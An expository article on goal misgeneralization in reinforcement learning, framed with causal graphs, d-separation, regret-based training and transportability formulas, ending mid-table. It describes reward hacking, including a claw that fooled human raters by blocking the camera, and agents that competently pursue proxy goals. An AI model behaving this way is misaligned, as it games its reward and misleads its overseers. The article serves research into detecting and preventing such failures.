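# Causal models of distribution shift and the problem of goal misgeneralization

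## Background: policies, rewards and causal graphs

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. It can happen even when the designers rewarded the right behaviour throughout training. The usual explanation is that the intended goal and some proxy for it always occurred together during training, so rewarding one also rewarded the other. When conditions change and the two no longer occur together, the system may pursue the proxy.

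Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that works out what would happen if someone changed part of a system. Correlations that hold in one environment and break in another are among its central topics. Its models can describe a change of environment quite exactly, but it is much less clear that they can describe a goal, or be used to determine whether a goal or a skill failed to carry over.

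### A game with a coin and a wall

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the *agent*, by scoring what it does. The agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly involving chance, that it uses to choose actions based on its observations. The score is the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy over many attempts toward actions that scored higher. After training, the designers deploy the policy, meaning they put it to use. The training distribution consists of the situations the policy encounters in training and their probabilities, and the deployment distribution is the equivalent for deployment. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*.

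The two-ended level is a small game that illustrates the problem. The level has a left end and a right end, with a coin at one end and a wall at either the same end or the opposite one. The agent sees both and picks an end to run to, earning a reward of 1 if the coin is there and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin and the wall are always at the same end. In deployment, each is placed at the left or right end independently and with equal probability, so they are together only half the time.

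Three policies all earn 1 on every training level. The coin-follower runs to the coin and the wall-follower runs to the wall. The broken policy solves the training levels by a method that doesn't work in deployment, such as memorising them one by one, so in deployment it picks an end at random. The coin-follower still earns 1 in deployment. The wall-follower averages 1/2 because the coin is at the same end as the wall in half the levels, and the broken policy also averages 1/2.

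The wall-follower is a case of goal misgeneralization because it stays competent in the new environment but pursues a proxy goal, the wall, instead of the intended goal, the coin. The broken policy is a capability failure because it no longer does anything competent there. In this example, reward alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

The game is a simplified version of an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on a platform game whose coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and then placed the coin at random. The agents mostly ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. A single agent can also show both failures, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it had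 learned to follow a bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles while its score fell further and further below zero. Standing still would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's intact skill made the result worse.

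### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is a related failure with a different source. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its scores do not match the designer's actual preferences, and defines reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting the mismatch. In one of its examples, a simulated claw trained on human ratings to grab a ball learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the raters scored it accordingly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds cases where the scoring rule is reasonable but a glitch in the environment lets the agent skip the task, though it describes the border between these cases and flawed scoring as fuzzy.

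Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is entirely correct. Under the original reward, the wall-follower in the two-ended level earns 0 whenever the coin is at the other end. If the designers wanted the coin but wired the reward to a pressure pad at the foot of the wall, the same agent would earn full reward in deployment too, which is reward hacking. A rough way to distinguish the two is to apply the training reward to the agent's behaviour in deployment. A high score for behaviour nobody wanted suggests that the reward is flawed, while a low score suggests that the learner, as Ward, Everitt and colleagues put it, extrapolated possibly correct feedback in unintended ways.

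The test works only because someone can apply the reward outside training. During training, the pad reward and the coin reward give every policy the same score on every level, so the agent gets no more information from the correct reward than from the wrong one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition under which a true reward and a substitute form a hackable pair if, for some two policies, the substitute gives the higher score to the one that is truly worse. The coin and pad rewards form such a pair on the deployment levels, where the pad reward ranks the wall-follower above the coin-follower, but not on the training levels, where both rewards rank all policies the same way.

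Researchers do not use the term "goal misgeneralization" consistently. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trains on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always in the same position, and it learns to choose that position. Every reward is correct, so this is goal misgeneralization in the sense used here. The paper also treats it as such, but much of the literature on language models calls all such failures reward hacking.

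### Structural causal models

A table of how often things occur together is not enough to predict the effect of a change. Pearl (2009) states in *Causal inference in statistics* that nothing in a probability distribution determines how that distribution would differ if outside conditions changed, so this information has to come from causal assumptions about which relationships stay the same. In the training levels, for example, the coin and the wall always coincide. This would happen if the designer placed the wall first and then the coin beside it, placed the coin first and then the wall, or placed both using a single random draw. If someone moved the wall to the other end by hand, the coin would move with it only in the first case.

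A *structural causal model* makes causal assumptions explicit. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines it as having four parts: background inputs that the model leaves unexplained, the variables of interest, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and the background inputs, and a probability distribution over the background inputs. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each direct cause in its equation. The equations are assignments and work in one direction only, so an equation that computes a symptom from a disease does not imply that treating the symptom will cure the disease.

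Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, use a garden with three variables. It rains on 30% of days. The sprinkler is on exactly when it does not rain. The grass is green if it rains or the sprinkler is on. The graph has arrows from rain to sprinkler, from rain to grass, and from sprinkler to grass, and the three variables take on the three roles that matter in what follows:

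- Rain is a *confounder* of sprinkler and grass, because it influences both.
- The sprinkler is a *mediator* between rain and grass, because part of the rain's influence passes through it.
- Grass is a *common effect* of rain and sprinkler, also known as a collider, because two arrows meet there.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it means deleting the arrows into that variable. In this garden the grass is green every day. A gardener who looks only at days when the sprinkler is off will always find green grass, because those are the rainy days, and may conclude that the sprinkler is useless. If the gardener switches it off for good, the grass will be green only on the 30% of days when it rains. So P(green | off) = 1, while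 P(green | do(off)) = 0.3.

Now let a fault, which no one records and which has nothing to do with the weather, reverse the sprinkler on one day in ten. The fault is a second background input. A hundred typical days look like this:

| Weather | Sprinkler | Days | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | off | 27 | green |
| Rain | on | 3 | green |
| Dry | on | 63 | green |
| Dry | off | 7 | not green |

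Of the 34 days with the sprinkler off, 27 have green grass, so P(green | off) is about 0.79. The true effect of switching it off is still 0.3. The gap comes entirely from the weights, since 79% of the sprinkler-off days are rainy against 30% of all days. Writing z for the weather, x for the sprinkler and y for the grass, the two quantities are

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

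with both sums running over the values of z. The second line is the adjustment formula. It gives 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3, which is the right answer from records alone, provided the graph is right.

The formula also needs a record of every combination. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) lists this requirement as positivity. Repairing the fault empties the last row of the table, because the sprinkler is then on every dry day. The formula therefore has no data on the state of the grass on a dry day with the sprinkler off. The training data for the two-ended level has the same gap, since no training level has the coin at one end and the wall at the other.

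### The game as a causal model

Let W be the wall's end, C the coin's end, A the end the agent chooses and R the reward. One way to write the training environment is:

- W comes from a fair toss.
- C = W.
- A = the policy, applied to C and W.
- R = 1 if A = C, and 0 otherwise.

In the model, the policy is the equation for A, which is A = C for the coin-follower and A = W for the wall-follower. Deployment replaces only the model's second equation, the one for C, with an independent fair toss. This replacement is the same for every policy. Selection diagrams mark a replaced equation with an extra node pointing into its variable.

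This way of describing deployment assumes what Wang and colleagues call autonomy, meaning that changing one equation leaves the others unchanged. They warn that this can fail, for instance when receiving a treatment changes how a patient behaves. The assumption seems reasonable for a policy frozen before release. If the agent kept learning after release, the new coin placements would change the equation for its policy, and the model would need another equation to represent that change.

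### Which paths carry association

Two variables can be associated without either causing the other, and the graph shows where this is possible. A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows connecting them, whichever way each arrow points. Whether a path carries association depends on the variables in between. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) sorts these variables into three archetypes, all of which appear in the two-ended level.

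In a *chain*, all the arrows point the same way. For a coin-following agent in training, W → C → A is a chain, and the wall predicts the agent's choice through the coin. Once we know which end the coin is at, the wall adds no information about the agent's choice.

In a *fork*, one variable has arrows out to both sides. With a wall-follower in training, C ← W → A is a fork. The agent's choice matches the coin on every level, but the coin does not influence the choice. This is a *spurious correlation*, and it can vanish when the environment changes. It also disappears if we look only at levels with the wall on the left. The weather in the garden example is a shared cause of the same kind. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) gives another example, in which students' course load affects both their caffeine intake and their grades.

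Conditioning on a *collider*, a variable where two arrows meet, opens a path that is otherwise blocked. Pearl's 2009 survey illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Once we learn that at least one came up tails, a head on the first guarantees a tail on the second. In the two-ended level the reward is a collider, C → R ← A. The broken policy's choices in deployment do not depend on the coin, but anyone who keeps only the levels where it earned 1 will find that it ran to the coin every time. Keeping only those levels would also make the wall-follower look like a coin-follower.

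The general rule is called *d-separation*. A set Z of variables blocks a path if the path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider whose middle variable and everything downstream of it are outside Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z. The converse can fail, because exact or deterministic relationships may produce independences that the graph does not imply.

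The coin-follower's graph implies that A is independent of W given C, and the wall-follower's graph implies that A is independent of C given W. The training records satisfy both conditions, whichever policy produced them, because fixing either C or W also fixes the other. No statistical test on those records can therefore show whether the arrow into A comes from C or from W.

Deployment records can reveal that an agent follows the policy A = W, which a graph shows as an arrow from W to A, but the policy alone doesn't establish that the agent has the wrong goal. The agent may be after the wall, or it may be after the coin and either mistake the wall for it or expect coins to be beside walls. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with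 two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores them. They point out that a better predictor would probably reduce capability failures, but that with a biased scorer it could make the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Anyone trying to fix the agent therefore needs to know whether the fault is in the predictor or the scorer. The four lines that describe the two-ended level have a single equation for what the agent does, with no separate entry for either model. This leaves open which part of a causal model, if any, shows that a goal rather than a skill failed to carry over.

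## How goal misgeneralization has been defined

The best-known definitions of goal misgeneralization rely on how an agent behaves in the new environment, on what a little extra training could get it to do, or on which situations its training included. None of them uses causal graphs. A causal account should classify cases the same way when these definitions agree, and should explain what the disagreement is about when they don't.

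### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the *intended objective*, the reward used in training, from the *behavioural objective*, the reward the agent appears to optimise after the environment changes. In goal misgeneralization the two differ. The main difficulty is deciding when behaviour counts as pursuing any objective.

For this they use a framework from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018). It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can describe the same system either mechanically or in terms of beliefs and goals. Most people find the mechanical description more helpful for planets and the other more helpful for animals. In the formal version, a *device* is a system described directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is a system described by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives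 the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, based only on its behaviour.

Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the record of the states a policy passed through and the actions it took. The definition compares two probabilities for τ, the *agent mixture* and the *device mixture*:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over possible devices d

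Here η_agt(R) is a prior, meaning how plausible R is as an objective before anyone has observed the policy, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The second line defines p_dev(τ) in the same way for devices, which are fixed policies. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces in the test environment. The probability that R is the policy's behavioural objective is then proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

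The two-ended level has four versions, one for each arrangement of coin and wall. Suppose the only candidate rewards are for reaching the coin and for reaching the wall, each with prior 1/2, and that an agent always reaches the end its reward favours. A device is a table that lists an end for each of the four arrangements, so there are 2⁴ = 16 devices, each with prior 1/16. The wall-follower's four choices have probability 1/2 under the agent mixture, because the wall reward predicts all of them and the coin reward does not. They have probability 1/16 under the device mixture. The wall-follower therefore counts as an agent by a factor of 8, with all the weight on the wall reward as its objective.

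The broken policy could produce any of 16 patterns of choices on those levels, and 14 of them fit neither reward. The agent mixture gives each of these 14 a probability of 0, while the device mixture gives each 1/16. In general, the agent mixture gives the observed behaviour a higher probability than the device mixture does when one goal accounts for behaviour in many situations that a table would have to list one at a time.

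Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid in which a policy moves one square at a time toward a goal square. They scripted four kinds of trajectory, each starting from a random square, and computed both mixtures without training anything. A smaller number in the middle columns means a higher probability.

| Trajectory | What the script does | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
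|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual place, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps, unless it happens to meet a memorised path to the goal | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

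If the logarithms are natural, the misgeneralizing trajectories are about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The capability failure is correctly classified as a device, but by a gap of only 3 units, compared with 15 to 20 in the other three rows.

These figures depend on how the researchers set up the two mixtures. The candidate objectives were every accessible square plus the moving goal, all equally likely, so they always included the true objective. The agents in the mixture had access to their own position and the goal's position, while the devices registered only what kind of square lay directly ahead. A device that also registered its position could have imitated more of the purposeful paths. The check therefore shows that the definition can work when someone has chosen suitable priors, but it provides little evidence about a neural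 network in a rich environment. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the sums soon become intractable.

In the two-ended level, whether the wall-follower counts as an agent depends on the prior over rewards. If the wall reward's prior falls from 1/2 to 1/20 and the coin's rises to 19/20, the wall-follower's choices have probability 1/20 under the agent mixture, which is less than the 1/16 they have under the device mixture. The same policy then counts as a device, so its failure is no longer goal misgeneralization under this definition. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that there are in general many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. If so, it is doubtful that an algorithm can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

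### Goals the agent could still achieve

Shah and colleagues use no priors, and their definition covers any learning system. They call a model *capable* of a task in a given setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training briefly on a small data set. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if the model does the corresponding task well without tuning. Every goal in this sense is also a capability. A model can have several goals at once, and none of them has to be represented inside it.

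Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions in the test setting: the model is capable of pursuing the intended goal, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The definition used by Langosco and colleagues has no counterpart to the capability condition. Shah and colleagues added it because they would say that a model that could not pursue the intended goal in the new setting had a capability failure, however purposeful its behaviour looked.

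Shah and colleagues illustrate capability with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it learns the three weights from her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features. The weights 1, −5 and 2 fit her past choices equally well. An assistant that learns these weights favours expensive night flights, and in the test case it books the worst flight on the list. To judge its capability, Shah and colleagues assume that tuning means setting the weights by hand. Under that assumption, the assistant could easily book the flights Alice wants, so this is goal misgeneralization. It could not pick the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for them.

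The same idea produces a case on which the two definitions disagree. Suppose a second wall-follower has a faulty camera that never registers coins, in training or in deployment. This blind wall-follower earns full reward in training by running to the wall, and in deployment it makes the same choices as the ordinary one. The agent and device mixtures depend only on those choices, so with the 1/2 priors its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a capability failure, because no quick tuning can make a policy run to a coin it has no information about.

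The disagreement can also go the other way. With the wall's prior at 1/20, the ordinary wall-follower is a device under the mixtures. It still counts as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, because it reaches the wall every time and could quickly learn to run to the coin, since both objects are in view.

If the concern is damage in deployment, it makes sense to group the blind wall-follower with the ordinary one, because both competently go to the wrong place. For repair, it makes more sense to separate them, because the ordinary one needs more varied training levels and the blind one needs a new camera. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a definition that groups them together. An agent meets it if it is robustly capable with respect to some other utility function, a score for outcomes that plays the role of the reward here, while being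 very suboptimal with respect to the one used in training.

The two wall-followers are also a problem for a causal account. In deployment, both have the equation A = W and therefore the same causal graph, with no arrow from C to A. They differ in whether brief tuning could add that arrow. Representing this difference would require modeling how tuning changes the policy as well as the policy itself.

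The capability condition depends on what counts as quick tuning, a notion Shah and colleagues describe as provisional. The more tuning someone allows, the more failures meet the condition. For example, if replacing the camera counts as quick tuning, the blind wall-follower has misgeneralized its goal.

### What counts as low reward

Both definitions also need a way to tell that the agent has done badly. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Langosco and colleagues formalise goal-directedness but never define low reward. Shah and colleagues don't set a reference value either, although they show a random policy's score for comparison in two of their examples.

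In the two-ended level, whether the wall-follower did badly depends on the reference value. Its average deployment score of 1/2 is low compared with the best possible score of 1, equal to the average from choosing randomly, and better than the score of 0 when there is no agent to collect the coin. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent, whose score fell below zero while it followed the wrong bot, did badly by all three standards.

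*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* proposes two reference values of its own, for the separate purpose of identifying disasters. The baseline value V₀ is the value attained if no agent is deployed. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection to what the designer wants, roughly a world without the benefits of past human effort. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

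V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V₀

In a worked example, human activity gradually moves a grid's state toward what the designer prefers. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent scoring 3.9 would have undone half of the difference. This scale measures harm, so goal misgeneralization can occur without affecting the score, as in the wall-follower example.

### Distinguishing levels

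*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) measures performance against the best possible policy. It describes the environments in which a policy could pursue a proxy and training would not correct it, but does not try to determine whether a policy has a goal.

Their environment is a collection of levels, with one reward function for the true goal and another for the proxy. Let V(π; θ) be the expected total reward that policy π earns on level θ under the true goal, with later rewards discounted. The *regret* of π on that level is its shortfall from the best policy:

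G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* by a margin m if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret greater than m under the true goal. In the two-ended example, levels with the coin at the wall are non-distinguishing. When the coin is at the other end, running to the wall has a regret of 1, so those levels are distinguishing by any margin below 1.

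A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is an increase in the probability of distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. For the two-ended level, α = 0 and β = 1/2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are most interested in cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

These two numbers don't identify which mechanism changed. Suppose the training designer had placed the coin first and put the wall next to it, and someone then scattered the walls at random in deployment. The mix of levels in both training and deployment would be the same as before, and so would α and β, but a different equation in the causal model would have changed.

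Ordinary training maximises average reward over the training levels but rarely finds the exact optimum. Let ε be the amount by which it may fall short, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, then some policy within ε of the best training score is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βm short of the best true score. For example, if the coin is away from the wall in one training level in a hundred, the wall-follower still averages 0.99 in training. The theorem doesn't model which policies a learning algorithm tends to find, so it shows only that training can fail to rule out such a policy.

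### Training on regret

Minimax regret training replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary that chooses the levels on which the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy learns to reduce its regret on them. A level's regret does not depend on how often the level occurs in the original mix. The wall-follower has a regret of 0 on every level where the coin and wall are together and 1 on every level where they are apart, so an ideal adversary would choose only levels where they are apart, even if those made up one in a million of the original mix.

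This works because a policy that observes the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has expected regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the deployment mix, whatever α was.

The argument does not apply to a policy that cannot observe the whole level. The blind wall-follower has the same information whether the coin is beside the wall or at the other end, so any rule that does well in one case does badly in the other. Its worst-case regret is lowest if it picks an end at random. Minimax regret training would therefore turn it into something like the broken policy, earning 1/2 even on the training levels where following the wall earned 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the theorem for partly observed environments includes an extra term for such losses.

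Regret also works better than training on the levels where the policy scores worst. Some mazes have no route to the reward. Every policy, including the best one, scores 0 on them, so their regret is also 0. An adversary that selects for low scores collects these mazes, although the policy learns nothing from them. In one experiment they made up about 80% of the levels the adversary stored for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels with the reward in its usual place.

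Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games where the agent is a mouse. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and scored the trained policies on mazes that were almost all distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed for the policy to generalize correctly.

| Game | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
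|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese can be anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish usually apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key each | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

To confirm that low scores meant goal misgeneralization, the researchers also showed that the policies still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and that they scored highly on distinguishing levels when judged by the proxy reward, which was not used in training. This is a practical test for goal misgeneralization, but someone has to name the proxy beforehand. Keys and Chests had no clean proxy reward, so there the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying.

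The experiments compared two regret-based methods with ordinary training. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels, samples new ones from the training mix and replays those with the highest regret. ACCEL does the same and also makes 12 small random edits to stored levels to produce similar ones. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score on a level. The researchers used either the highest score the agent had achieved on that level or an exact answer from a path-finding algorithm.

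In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalized correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, and some needed fewer, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three games at every positive α, down to 0.001%. But ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels in that game, so the agent seldom achieves a high score by chance. The estimate of the best possible score is then too low, which makes the regret on high-regret levels look small. The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to run.

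Longer training only partly substituted for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing as it continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million.

Misgeneralization also depended on how the policy received its observations. In the main experiments with this game, the input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which makes the dish easier to learn from. With one copy of each, every method, including ordinary training, was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Both versions had the same levels and reward, so α and β alone do not determine whether a policy will misgeneralize.

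At α = 0, the main version of ACCEL could not find distinguishing levels because its edits could not create them. A version whose edits could move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, filled its store with distinguishing levels and generalized correctly even at α = 0. In the two-ended level, this corresponds to letting the adversary move the coin away from the wall. The method therefore needs a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels and a reward that is still correct on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both as assumptions and warn that in practice reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

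## Selection diagrams and transport formulas

The shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment do not show which equation of the causal model changed. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) introduced a notation for marking which one did. The paper addresses a problem from medicine and social science, where researchers run an experiment in one population and want to predict the treatment's effect in another that they can only observe.

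The running example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles, the source, whose results someone wants to use in New York, the target. The researchers have the trial results and ordinary records from both cities. P denotes probabilities in Los Angeles and P* denotes probabilities in New York. The researchers want P*(y | do(x)), the probability of outcome y if everyone in New York received treatment x. The New York records do not give it directly, because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't.

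### Marking where two populations may differ

The method starts with a structural causal model for each of two populations. The models have the same graph, but their equations and the distributions of their background inputs may differ. Wherever the models might differ, the analyst adds a *selection node* S with an arrow into the affected variable. The graph with these nodes added is called a *selection diagram*.

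A selection node works like a switch, with one setting for Los Angeles and another, s*, for New York. So P*(y | do(x)) equals P(y | do(x), s*), and the analyst can use d-separation to check whether a given quantity depends on the city.

Omitting a selection node is a strong assumption because it means the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations, while including one only allows the mechanism to differ. If every variable has a selection node, the trial in Los Angeles can't be used to estimate effects in New York. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, point out that the assumption also covers unrecorded influences. If a hidden cause of two variables has a different distribution in the target population, both variables need a selection node.

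They also warn that equal distributions of the observed variables are not enough to justify leaving a node out. In the two-ended level, for example, the coin is at the left end in half of all levels in both training and deployment, but its equation changes from C = W to an independent toss, so the selection diagram needs S → C. The diagram needs no node at the agent's choice, as long as the designers freeze the policy before deployment.

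### When a result transports

An effect is *transportable* if the three sources of information determine P*(y | do(x)) in every pair of models that fits the selection diagram. Researchers show that an effect is transportable by deriving a formula for P*(y | do(x)) in terms of that information. Finding two pairs of models that fit the diagram and match on all the information, but have different values of P*(y | do(x)), is enough to show that the effect is not transportable.

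The derivations use the *do-calculus*, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. Each rule has an exact d-separation condition, which the analyst checks after deleting certain arrows from the graph. Roughly, the rules are:

- An observation can be dropped or added if it carries no further information about the outcome.
- An action do(z) can be exchanged for an observation of z if the only association between Z and the outcome comes from the effect of Z.
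- An action can be dropped or added if it has no effect on the outcome.

Under the transportability theorem, the effect P(y | do(x), s*) is transportable if these rules can turn it into an expression where S appears only in terms without a do. A term with S and no do describes what ordinarily happens in New York, so it can be estimated from records there. A term with a do and no S is the same in both cities, so it can be estimated from the trial. Only a term with both would require an experiment in New York.

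### A different age mix

Suppose New Yorkers are older on average. Let Z be a person's age group, which influences both whether they seek treatment and how they respond to it. The selection diagram has S → Z and no selection node at the outcome, so it assumes that people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. Averaging over age groups gives

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

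= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

with both sums running over z. In the first factor, age blocks the only path from S to the outcome once the arrows into X are gone, so s* can be dropped. In the second factor, treatment does not change anyone's age, so do(x) can be dropped, which leaves the age distribution in New York. Machine learning researchers call a change of this kind, where the mix of inputs changes but the response to them does not, a covariate shift.

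Suppose that 80% of treated young people and 40% of treated old people in the trial recover. If half the people in Los Angeles are young, treating everyone there would give a recovery rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. If only a quarter of New Yorkers are young, treating everyone there would give a rate of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5. Using the Los Angeles figure for New York would overstate the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

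Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables *S-admissible* if it blocks every path from S to the outcome, given the treatment X and with the arrows into X deleted. A selection node that points only at the treatment never matters, because do(x) overrides any difference in how eager New Yorkers are to take the drug.

Reweighting by the wrong variable can introduce an error. Suppose the researchers never recorded age but did record scores on a language test, which have no effect on treatment or recovery. In Los Angeles, 90% of young people and 10% of old people score high. The recovery rate under treatment is then 0.76 among high scorers and 0.44 among the rest. In New York only 30% of people score high, and two different things could explain this:

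| Explanation | Selection node | True rate in New York | Copying Los Angeles | Reweighting by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of New Yorkers are young, but only half of the young score high | At the score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.536 |
| A quarter of New Yorkers are young, and scores depend on age as in Los Angeles | At age | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.536 |

In the first row, the test score is a collider between S and age. Conditioning on it opens a path from S to recovery, so the researchers should ignore the scores. In the second row, neither method gives the right answer. The share of high scorers is the same in both rows, so someone who knows only that share cannot tell which row applies. Pearl and Bareinboim describe transportability as a causal notion, not a statistical one.

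### A difference between treatment and outcome

The populations may also differ in a variable that the treatment affects. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers cholesterol and that people with lower cholesterol have less heart disease. Manufacturers then start selling other products that reduce cholesterol, and this changes how cholesterol responds to the drug. The source is now the population at the time of the trial, and the target is the same population some years later. The diagram has X → Z → Y, a direct arrow X → Y, and S → Z, where Z is cholesterol. Unrecorded factors may influence both who takes the drug and who gets heart disease. The formula becomes

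P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The first factor again comes from the trial. The weights are now the proportions of people at each cholesterol level among those in the target population who take the drug, because cholesterol, unlike age, is partly a result of the treatment.

Suppose that in the trial, 90% of treated people who reached low cholesterol stayed healthy, compared with 50% of treated people who did not reach it. If 80% of treated people reached low cholesterol, then 82% of the treated group stayed healthy. In the later population, a third of people take the drug. Half of those who take it have low cholesterol, as do a fifth of those who don't. The correct weights are the shares of drug takers with and without low cholesterol, which are one half each and give 0.7. The age formula would instead use weights of 0.3 and 0.7, because 30% of the whole population has low cholesterol.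 These give 0.62, which is too low because the weights reflect the cholesterol levels of people who never took the drug.

The formula can use P*(z | x) in place of P*(z | do(x)) only if no unrecorded factor influences both taking the drug and cholesterol. If health-conscious people are more likely both to take the drug and to eat well, the effect is not transportable, even though no selection node points at the outcome. A new trial in the later population would solve this, and it would only have to measure cholesterol, without waiting for heart disease to develop.

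Sometimes an extra measurement can replace the new trial. Suppose health-conscious people also absorb more of the drug, so habits influence both X and the amount of drug in the blood, W, but cholesterol depends on the drug and on these habits only through W. The formula is then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) Σ P(w | do(x)) P*(z | w)

with the outer sum over z and the inner sum over w. The original trial supplies the first two factors, and ordinary records from the later population supply the third. A transport formula therefore also shows researchers what they need to measure, and where.

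### A difference in the outcome itself

If S points at the outcome, people in New York may respond differently to the drug even when they match people in Los Angeles in every recorded way. Without outcome data from New York, the trial and the diagram are consistent with any recovery rate there between 0 and 1.

Ordinary records from New York are enough to estimate the treatment's effect there if nothing unrecorded influences both treatment and recovery. In that case P*(y | do(x)) = P*(y | x), and the trial is not needed. Pearl and Bareinboim call this *trivial transportability*.

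If there is a hidden common cause, the effect is not transportable even with New York records. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this by constructing two models. In medical terms, half the people in each city have a hidden trait, and people take the drug exactly when they have it. In Los Angeles, a person recovers if they have exactly one of the drug and the trait. New York follows one of two other rules:

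| | Los Angeles | New York, if people recover with both or neither | New York, if everyone recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate in ordinary records | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovery rate if everyone takes the drug | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

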